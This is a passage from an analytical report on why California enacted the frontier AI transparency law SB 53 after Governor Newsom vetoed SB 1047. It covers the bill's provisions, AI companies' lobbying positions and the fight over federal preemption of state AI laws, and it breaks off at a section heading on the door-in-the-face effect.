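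The narrower definition of a critical safety incident probably matters more. The July version required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the final definition covers such access only if it results in death or bodily injury. Theft is dangerous even before anyone is hurt, because someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press. The final law also dropped a duty to tell the state when a model first reached a danger threshold that its developer had set.

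The whistleblower protections were cut so that they no longer covered contractors, advisers, board members, or employees outside safety roles. The San Francisco Public Press noted in a second article, on whistleblowers, that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that companies had worried about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets, and that Encode took the concern about trade secrets seriously.

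The same article overstates the cut when it reports that, before harm occurs, the law protects only employees who predict a catastrophe. An employee in a safety role may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and may also report a breach of SB 53, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Existing state law also protects other employees who report that their company has broken SB 53. They do not get SB 53's new protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, so an engineer outside the safety team who sees a frightening but lawful experiment has less protection than under the July text.

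Nobody has publicly explained who asked for each change, so it is impossible to say which cuts, if any, Newsom required. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the discussions had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said less than a week after the final votes that he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to answer further questions.

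### Did lighter content decide the outcome?

The best evidence that the shift made SB 53 passable is that the bill addresses Newsom's complaint about stringent standards. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable measures, build a shutdown capability and withhold unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 requires none of this. Anthropic drew the same contrast in its letter of support, praising disclosure over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

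*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) also names three opponents of SB 1047 who praised SB 53 as more balanced and realistic: Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Ben Brooks, a researcher at Harvard; and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. None of them had a vote, but their support for SB 53 suggests that at least some of the opposition in 2024 was to SB 1047's provisions rather than to any law on frontier AI.

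The votes in the Legislature are less informative. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the final SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. SB 53 did better in the Assembly, with only seven votes against it, and about the same in the Senate, where LegiScan records a vote of 29 to 8. SB 53's lighter content may have won over some Assembly members, but Wiener already had the majorities he needed with SB 1047.

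Newsom's stated views support the content explanation less well. SB 53 kept the computing threshold he had criticised and added a revenue test. In a joint letter, the three trade groups repeated their argument against SB 1047 that a small company could build a dangerous model, and they quoted Newsom's working group in support. Newsom signed anyway, so this objection cannot have been decisive by itself. He had not asked for weaker penalties either, and those in SB 53 are mild for companies of this size.

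Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after Wiener had softened it. If the bills' content explains their different outcomes, either a particular feature of the final SB 1047 must have been unacceptable or the bill as a whole must still have been too burdensome.

The most likely candidate is the binding standard of care. This makes Wiener's remark about liability more plausible than it seems from the veto message, which doesn't mention liability. A court cannot hold a developer liable for inadequate precautions unless the law or a judge gives some indication of what adequate precautions are. Newsom objected to the standards and Wiener gave up the liability, but in practice these were two parts of the same scheme. Because Wiener removed them together, along with yearly audits from 2026 and the Board of Frontier Models, nobody can tell whether Newsom would have accepted a bill that kept one of them.

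The case is much weaker for the cuts made in August and September. The July version was already a transparency bill. It had no standard of care and no liability for harm, and its audits would have begun three years after Newsom's last term ended. The cuts did not win over the main trade groups, who thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Newsom might well have signed the July version, but his office took part in the talks that produced the final text and may have made some of the cuts a condition of his support.

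Newsom therefore probably would not have signed SB 53 without its lighter content, but that does not rule out the claim that the veto helped. Wiener moved from liability to transparency because liability had failed. Anthropic likewise wrote in its letter that its support followed careful thought about the lessons of SB 1047. Newsom might have signed a disclosure bill in 2024, but Wiener did not yet know that he needed to write one.

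### Is transparency without liability worth having?

A harsher version of the content explanation is that SB 53 passed because it gave the industry what it wanted. *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, takes this view in its headline. Anthropic's letter supports it to some extent, since the company wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, which suggests these companies would have to change little to comply.

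Trade groups still objected to SB 53's whistleblower rules, the size of its fines, the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the regular summaries of internal risks. Most of the industry would have preferred no state law at all, so it goes too far to say that SB 53 was what the industry wanted. But companies could tolerate the bill, and some resisted it less than SB 1047, partly for reasons beyond its text.

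Supporters of stricter rules had more specific complaints. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that the final whistleblower protections covered too few people and too few dangers. SB 53 fines developers for failing to disclose, report or keep their promises, not for deaths, so the newspaper misread the law when it calculated that a $1 million fine for an incident that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. But the law does lack a strong financial deterrent. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law depends mostly on the company's fear of being caught in a lie. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival, still thought a small fine was better than none, because without one companies would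 have no reason to comply.

Woodside replied to critics that transparency requirements are "evidence-generating policy". He argued that nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, so the state should first learn what developers do and what goes wrong, then use that knowledge to write better rules. This is essentially the working group's reasoning, and it addresses the complaint that a disclosure law does not directly make anyone safer. Anthropic argued that the law also has a more immediate benefit. Without a legal duty to disclose, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes, and SB 53 removes some of that temptation by binding all the largest developers at once.

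The argument from evidence is a good defence of the July bill but a weaker one of the law that passed, because many of the late cuts removed sources of evidence. Audits would have shown whether companies' promises were clear enough to test and whether companies kept them. Reports of stolen weights would have warned the state before anyone died, and contractors often see problems that a company's own safety staff miss or ignore. The remaining evidence is mostly what developers choose to write about themselves, along with reports of serious incidents and warnings from a small group of employees. The state will publish yearly summaries of these reports and warnings from 2027, without naming the companies.

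Even good evidence helps only if legislators act on it. The Legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation, and that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty. Six weeks after Newsom signed the law, Wiener said he had no plans to update it. Rosenberg judged that SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if it were the only AI safety law California ever passed.

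## Why did AI companies resist SB 53 less than SB 1047?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. A year later, none of them formally opposed SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it after giving SB 1047 only qualified support. This shift probably made SB 53 easier for Newsom to sign, but it counts as a separate cause only if the companies had some reason to relent besides the bill's lighter requirements.

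### Positions in 2024 and 2025

A company can endorse a bill, ask for changes, oppose it or say nothing. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a silent company may still lobby in private or let a trade association object on its behalf.

| Company or group | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Endorsed it on 8 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for an exemption without naming the bill; welcomed part of the law after the signing |
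| Google | Opposed | Registered no position |
| Meta | Opposed | Registered no position; called the law "a positive step" after the signing |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Registered no position; criticised the law after the signing |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed, and asked for a veto |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended, then asked for a veto |
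| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

Opponents of SB 1047 campaigned in public. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California if the bill passed (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had already warned that other states would copy it (Pluribus News, *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*). Google and Meta also criticized the bill, but said they supported reasonable regulation.

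In 2025 the companies mostly took their complaints to Wiener's office instead of the newspapers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They objected to needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, but no longer to liability.

Google and Meta's silence on SB 53 does not prove that they were content with it, because both belong to trade associations that opposed it (Gizmodo, *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*). *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Meta praised the law only after Newsom had signed it. Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, liked some of the law's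 provisions for startups but thought that regulating how companies develop AI was wrong.

### How many opponents each bill had

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of SB 53 listed nine opponents, all business associations. Five opposed the bill outright and four opposed it unless Wiener amended it. SB 1047 had many more opponents. Pluribus News, citing a Senate analysis, reported more than 150 organisations and individuals, over three times the number of supporters. The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, reported 165 companies and organisations. The two totals may reflect different dates or ways of counting.

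SB 53 did better than SB 1047 because the opposition disappeared. The number of supporters seems to have changed very little. The ratio that Pluribus News reported implies about 50 supporters for SB 1047, and the Assembly committee listed 54 for SB 53, counting three entries for Encode as one.

The totals probably exaggerate how far opinion in the industry moved. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed SB 1047, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies against the bill, so a few organisers could account for many of the names. The register for SB 53 shows nothing comparable.

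Startups had little to fear directly from either bill. SB 1047's cost threshold already excluded them, so SB 53's exemptions for smaller companies do not explain why the network stayed quiet. A better explanation is liability for other people's misuse, which was one of Li's objections to SB 1047. Startups feared it would lead developers to stop releasing open models.

### How Anthropic came to endorse SB 53

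Anthropic never opposed SB 1047 outright. In a July 2024 "Support If Amended" letter, it offered to back the bill in return for substantial changes. Most importantly, it wanted deterrence instead of "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state tell developers which precautions to take and sue them before anything had gone wrong. With deterrence, developers would choose their own precautions and answer for them if a disaster followed. Anthropic particularly disliked the planned Frontier Model Division, a state body whose guidance it expected to be too prescriptive.

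After Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 in August 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic approved of a clause under which courts would consider a developer's safety protocol when assessing its liability for harm, because this gave companies an incentive to think about foreseeable risks. It still worried that the audit rules and the Government Operations Agency's powers allowed some enforcement before any harm occurred.

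Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that technical mandates had "plagued" SB 1047, which was harsher than what it had told Newsom in 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was milder in an interview with KQED (2025). He said the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because he thought its core idea was good but feared that its precise tests would soon be out of date.

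SB 53 meets Anthropic's 2024 objections because it contains no prescriptive state guidance, and legislators had removed its audits by the end of August 2025. But it also omits liability for harm, which would have made deterrence work. Anthropic had not asked for less accountability after a disaster, so the pressure to abandon liability probably came mainly from others.

Anthropic's endorsement came ten days after the Assembly's appropriations committee began to weaken SB 53, and three days after the last amendments. The company may have been waiting for these cuts, though its announcement gives only limited evidence of that. It asked for three changes that would have strengthened the law: coverage of powerful models that a computing threshold might miss, more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had just taken a similar power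 away from the Attorney General. However, Anthropic did not ask them to restore the audits. Given its complaint about audits in 2024, that cut may have mattered to it, but most of the others probably did not.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom on 11 August, when SB 53 still required annual audits. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. His main example of a framework was the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The federal agency he had in mind was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies on testing frontier models.

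OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and was working with the federal government, so it would probably have qualified for the exemption immediately. It presented the request as a way to avoid duplication. The Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", Lehane wrote, as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with each state regulating transistors differently.

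Duplicate paperwork is a real burden, but the exemption would have removed much of what SB 53 added. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, notes that the European rules have developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish theirs. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments Transformer reported, doubted that OpenAI cared much about consistent rules across governments. He noted that it had never set out coherent principles for the federal regulation it said it preferred, and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

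Wiener granted a small part of the request. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules on incident reports, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The clause does not cover safety frameworks or mention the European Code. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". KQED linked to a Politico article on the September amendments whose web address refers to apparent input from OpenAI. That suggests the company influenced the final text, though not that it proposed this clause.

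### Why resistance weakened

AI companies resisted SB 53 less mostly because it imposed less on them. Wiener never put liability for harm into the bill, so the companies had no such provision to fight. When OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, SB 53 still included audits and a maximum penalty of $10 million, yet OpenAI asked for an exemption and did not attack the bill by name. The companies' public restraint therefore began before the late cuts to the bill, so the absence of liability explains it better than the loss of the audits.

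The cuts look more like a result of lobbying than a reason for the companies' restraint. According to an AI-generated abstract of *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025), a Politico article about the negotiations, large companies and venture capital groups successfully lobbied to remove the audits and raise the revenue threshold. The abstract is weak evidence, but Gizmodo, which also relied on Politico, reported that legislators lightened the duties of companies with less than $500 million in revenue partly at the industry's request. OpenAI, Google and Meta gained nothing from that change, because their revenue is far above either threshold. It helped smaller developers and their investors, which may be why McCune praised part of the law.

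Another explanation is that SB 53 codified what companies already did. Wiener's office advertised the bill in these terms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly observes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration before the Legislature voted on SB 1047 and still opposed the bill, so companies that make safety promises may not want a state to enforce them.

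The European Code fits the dates better, because the EU published it in July 2025, between the two decisions. By early September most frontier developers had signed it, according to Transformer. The signatories already had to write safety frameworks and documents describing each model, so SB 53 mainly required them to publish versions of work they were doing for the EU. Meta doesn't fit this explanation, because it had refused to sign the Code but stayed as quiet about SB 53 as Google did. OpenAI also used the overlap to argue against separate state rules. The Code probably lowered the cost of complying with SB 53 for most companies without making them want the bill. It would not have made SB 1047 cheap, because complying with the Code doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit over a disaster.

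If the Code made companies less resistant to SB 53, that is some evidence against the claim that SB 1047's defeat paved the way. The Code exists to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted before Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

A third possibility is that everyone learned from the fight over SB 1047 what the others could accept. Even before the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills, told Pluribus News that it had been "a huge learning year for everyone". Anthropic cited the lessons of SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53. In July 2025 Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI to ask for their views, according to *From veto to victory* (2025), a newsletter in which the technology policy organisation Project Liberty drew partly on Politico's reporting.

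Wiener had also corresponded with critics in 2024. The letter from Andreessen Horowitz was a reply to one he sent on 1 July that year, but by then he had been promoting SB 1047 for almost five months and the firm had already criticised it in public. In 2025 he approached the companies in the same month that he added the disclosure duties, before they had committed to opposing the bill. This may have helped to keep the argument private. He did not need a year of conflict to learn that companies dislike liability, but he could not so easily have known that Anthropic would support a binding disclosure law and that its larger competitors would not campaign against one.

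Finally, companies may have accepted SB 53 as a moderate model for a federal law. Project Liberty thought that most of them could accept the outcome, especially if it helped bring about federal legislation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised California's framework when Newsom signed it but told KQED that federal standards remained essential. But OpenAI had also wanted federal regulation in 2024, so that preference alone cannot explain why its behaviour changed. Most of the evidence also dates from after the signing, when companies had good reason to accept a law they could no longer stop.

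OpenAI had favored federal rules, but in August 2026 it asked California for more regulation after its own security incidents, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This suggests that its attitude to state law depends a good deal on its circumstances.

### Did the companies' acceptance lead Newsom to sign?

Newsom clearly cared how the industry would react. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, predicted the 2024 veto, reasoning that the governor regarded technology as a crown jewel of the state's economy. A year later Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, which supported SB 53, said of Newsom's incentives, "He needs money from the tech industry." While SB 53 awaited his signature, Newsom said that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry".

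Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have reassured Newsom, but it was probably not decisive. The company had told him in 2024 that SB 1047 would likely do more good than harm, and he vetoed it. In early September 2025, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month.

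The restraint of OpenAI, Google and Meta probably mattered more. Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of trade associations, but signing SB 1047 would have meant overruling all three companies, as well as eight members of Congress who had asked him for a veto and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who had called the bill "ill informed". If the three companies had campaigned against SB 53 as they had against SB 1047, he might well have vetoed it despite its lighter content.

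The companies' acceptance helped SB 53 get signed, but it was mostly not a separate cause, because they would very likely have objected to a bill that exposed them to liability. The clearest exception is the European Code, which made disclosure less burdensome for the companies that signed it and would have done so even if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047.

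## Did the fight over federal preemption push California to act?

In the spring of 2025, while SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the idea on 1 July. A week later Wiener added the disclosure duties that made SB 53 a frontier safety law. But his plans for the bill were older than the threat from Washington, so the timing is not good evidence that the threat pushed California to act.

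### The moratorium and its defeat

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill in May by a single vote, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The moratorium would have stopped states from passing new AI laws or enforcing existing ones, with no federal rules to replace them. California had a lot to lose, with 20 AI laws in force and 30 more proposals before the Legislature, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

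The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions in such bills that mainly concern matters other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to qualify for $500 million in new grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet access in places that lack it. Obsolete reported that a state that took any of the new money would also risk its share of the program's existing $42.5 billion. A state could still keep its AI laws by turning the new money down.

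Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Some Republican senators thought their own states had good AI laws, and some worried about the broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the critics, agreed with Cruz on a weaker version. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes it as a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then backed out of the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole provision, and the Senate passed the amendment 99–1.

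The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Cruz voted to delete his own language, as Communications Daily reported in *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). After the compromise collapsed, senators who favoured a moratorium had little to gain by defending it. The vote left states free to pass laws that summer, but Congress could easily return to preemption.

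### The federal and state dates compared

| 2025 | Washington | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | | Wiener introduces SB 53 and amends it into its first narrow version |
| March | | The working group publishes its draft report |
| May | The House passes the moratorium | The Senate passes the narrow SB 53, 37–0 |
| 5 June | A Senate committee publishes the version linked to broadband money | |
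| 17 June | | The working group publishes its final report |
| 1 July | The Senate removes the moratorium, 99–1 | An Assembly committee approves the narrow SB 53, 12–0 |
| 8 July | | Wiener adds the disclosure duties |
| September | House members press again for federal control | The Legislature passes SB 53 and Newsom signs it |

Wiener introduced SB 53 months before the moratorium was proposed, so the moratorium cannot explain why the bill existed. He would probably also have made the July amendments at about the same time if nobody in Congress had proposed a moratorium. He had been waiting for the working group's advice, which was due by the summer in any case. LegiScan also shows that by 12 June the Assembly had sent SB 53 to two committees. The second, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, heard it on 16 July, so Wiener had to add the new duties by early July if he wanted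 that committee to consider them.

The Senate vote probably did not prompt Wiener to expand SB 53, but it may have removed a reason to give up on the bill. Under the House version of the moratorium, California could have passed SB 53 but not enforced it unless a court struck the moratorium down. Under Cruz's version, the state could have enforced SB 53 at the cost of some broadband money, and legislators would have had to decide whether a disclosure law was worth it. After the moratorium's defeat on 1 July, they faced neither problem, which made SB 53 more worthwhile to pass.

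Encode AI (2025), one of SB 53's sponsors, connected the two events in its press release of 9 July, pointing out that Wiener's announcement came after the moratorium's defeat. In the same release, Teri Olle of the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action said that California should act "on the heels of the defeat" and in view of federal inaction. This is the most direct evidence of a link, but it comes from advocates who wanted to make the bill seem timely. The release mainly presents the amendments as the working group's recommendations. When the Office of Senator Scott Wiener argued for a signature in September, it relied on the working group and did not mention the moratorium.

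### How the fight could have helped SB 53

Legislators could unite against the moratorium even if they disagreed about how to regulate AI. On 20 May more than 30 California legislators from both parties, including Wiener, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Their letter, published in *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025), called a decade-long ban "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional". The legislators cited *Murphy v. NCAA*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot order states not to legislate. Bauer-Kahan, the first to sign, chaired the privacy committee that strengthened SB 53 in July.

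But the harms that the legislators listed were sexual images of children, deepfake nudes of minors, chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with children, and algorithms that show young people violent pornography. A member could sign to protect laws on those subjects and still dislike a law on catastrophic risk. Wiener also didn't much need extra unity, since both houses had passed SB 1047 without a threat of federal preemption. If the fight did rally legislators behind frontier regulation, the effect is hard to see in the Senate, where eight members voted against the final SB 53.

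The fight also drew attention to the lack of any federal rule. NOTUS reported that Blackburn told her colleagues the Senate had "proven that it cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws. Wiener argued similarly on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that California had passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality in 2018, and that seven years later Congress had passed neither. But people knew about Congress's inaction before 2025, and Newsom had already allowed for it in his SB 1047 veto message. The moratorium added the prospect that Congress would decline to regulate and also forbid the states to do so. That gave supporters of state laws a simpler argument, though it probably did not change many minds in Sacramento.

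Newsom could also use SB 53 to draw a contrast with Washington, which may have appealed to a governor with national ambitions. His signing message only partly supports this. He wrote that California was protecting its residents "while pressing the federal government to act on national standards". But he also wrote that oversight of AI involves working with the federal government, especially on national security, and he did not mention the moratorium. He could have drawn a similar contrast by signing SB 1047 in 2024, although it would have been weaker before Republicans had tried to block state laws.

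A moderate law was also attractive because Congress might copy it. In their letter, the 30-odd legislators accepted that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable, but they wanted states to provide templates for federal regulation in the meantime. Newsom similarly called SB 53 a chance to offer a "blueprint" beyond California. A law that many companies could tolerate was a more plausible template than SB 1047, so the prospect of a national debate gave California some reason to choose disclosure over liability. However, Wiener had given up liability after the veto, before the moratorium became an issue.

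Alan Rozenshtein, one of the podcast's hosts, questioned whether a state should set such a template. He thought states were right to regulate how people use AI in hiring or renting, where residents feel the effects. But how a company builds a frontier model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, which he saw as a reason to leave the matter to Congress. Wiener agreed that, ideally, Congress would do it. But he feared a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones, and he argued that any state may set conditions for companies that do business there. This is a good defence of California's legal right to act, but it does not fully answer Rozenshtein's objection, which was about who should decide.

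### How the threat could have held SB 53 back

Legislators may be reluctant to spend time on a law that Congress could soon cancel. In early June, Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* (2025) warned that the moratorium could hinder California's efforts to govern AI models, but the bills still moved forward. The fight also took up the time of SB 53's supporters. In a month and a half, Encode organised five open letters against the moratorium, signed by more than 150 organisations and 850 parents, though this work may also have strengthened its network.

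Federal pressure continued after the Senate vote. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan threatened to withhold money from states whose rules it thought would hinder innovation, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that a moratorium was "back in play" in Congress by the time SB 53 reached Newsom. Speakers at a House hearing that month insisted that the federal government must take the lead, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork of indecision’ from state AI laws* (2025). Newsom could have cited the uncertainty as a reason to wait, but the threat did not deter him from signing. It may, however, have made a clause on federal rules more attractive.

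### The clause on federal rules

The clause on federal rules, which met a small part of OpenAI's request, covers only reports of critical safety incidents. Legislators added it late, since it appears in the September summary of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection but not in the committee's July summary.

According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow to comply with California's reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to those rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. A developer that wants to use this route must declare so to the Office, and it violates SB 53 if it then fails to meet the federal standard.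 The Office must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

Suppose a federal agency asked developers, in voluntary guidance, to report dangerous incidents to it within ten days. If the Office designated the guidance, a developer could report to the agency alone. But once the developer declared that it intended to do so, California law would require it to follow the guidance. The clause thus spares developers from reporting the same incident twice but still requires them to report it once.

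In his signing message, Newsom treated the clause as a first step. He wrote that if Congress or the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, California would need to align its law with them to spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the Legislature to watch for such standards while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". But Wiener acknowledged on the podcast that Congress has the power to preempt the whole field, and a valid federal statute that did so would override SB 53 regardless of the clause, even if the statute were less protective.

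### What happened after Newsom signed

In November 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to add it to the annual defence bill, while the White House considered an executive order against those laws. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter to congressional leaders opposing both. Congress did not enact the moratorium, but President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order was signed.

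An executive order can direct lawsuits and withhold some funds, but Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The lawsuits that Broadband Breakfast describes, filed by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, were over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, not SB 53. Colorado replaced that act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based mainly on notices. The suits may have hastened the change, but Colorado was already struggling to implement the act in 2025.

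The White House also opposed a Utah bill much like SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286, which set similar thresholds to SB 53 and required similar safety plans and incident reports. It would also have required some developers to publish child protection plans for their chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

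That same month, Wiener told a conference in Washington that SB 53 would make a "good national standard", though not necessarily the only one (Route Fifty, 2026, *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption*). The White House instead published a legislative framework in March that called for a "minimally burdensome" standard. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers objected that companies would use such a provision to attack state laws in court.

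Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, so the bill threatened California's approach more directly than the executive order did, although the word "new" might protect a law already in force.

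On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn this ban into "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear whether SB 53 would count as more protective or who would decide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still wants one consistent standard for all 50 states. He argued that conflicting rules burden small businesses most.

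As of early December 2026, no federal statute has overridden SB 53. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a simple ban on state laws unlikely, but any federal law would normally still need Trump's signature.

### What the later events can tell us about 2025

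None of this could have caused Newsom to sign SB 53 in September 2025. The later attempts confirm that the threat to state laws outlasted the Senate vote, so a legislator who hurried that summer to pass a law before Congress tried again would have been right about the threat. But they do not show that any legislator reasoned that way. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act suggests that a law like SB 53 can serve as a national template for members of both parties. This makes it more plausible that Californians hoped for that in 2025, but the evidence that they did has to come from what they said at the time.

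The contrast with Utah is more useful because it suggests when federal pressure deters a state. A Republican White House has influence over Republican legislators that it lacks over California's Democrats. California also kept legislating after the executive order. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law to set standards for independent organisations that check AI systems, according to Mondaq (2026). So the threat of preemption probably did little to discourage California in 2025 either. Utah's experience also casts doubt on the idea that SB 53's moderation protects it from federal attack, since the White House thought a similar bill there could not be fixed.

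The fight over federal preemption gave SB 53's supporters a timely argument, and its outcome removed a serious obstacle, but the bill was already advancing. Any help it gave was mostly independent of SB 1047's defeat, because Congress was considering a moratorium on AI laws in every state, not responding to Newsom's veto. Fighting SB 1047 may have made Andreessen Horowitz and Meta keener to stop state AI laws altogether. Both opposed that bill, and Obsolete named them as the most aggressive actors behind the moratorium. But by Reason's count, nearly 1,000 other state AI bills were pending in mid-2025, so the industry had ample reason to want a moratorium even without SB 1047.

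## Did asking for more first make the smaller bill easier to accept?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same senator, a year later. Fundraisers and salespeople use the same sequence to exploit the door-in-the-face effect, in which people are more likely to accept a small request after refusing a larger one. The effect is real but small, and it depends on conditions that the two bills only partly met.

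### The experiments

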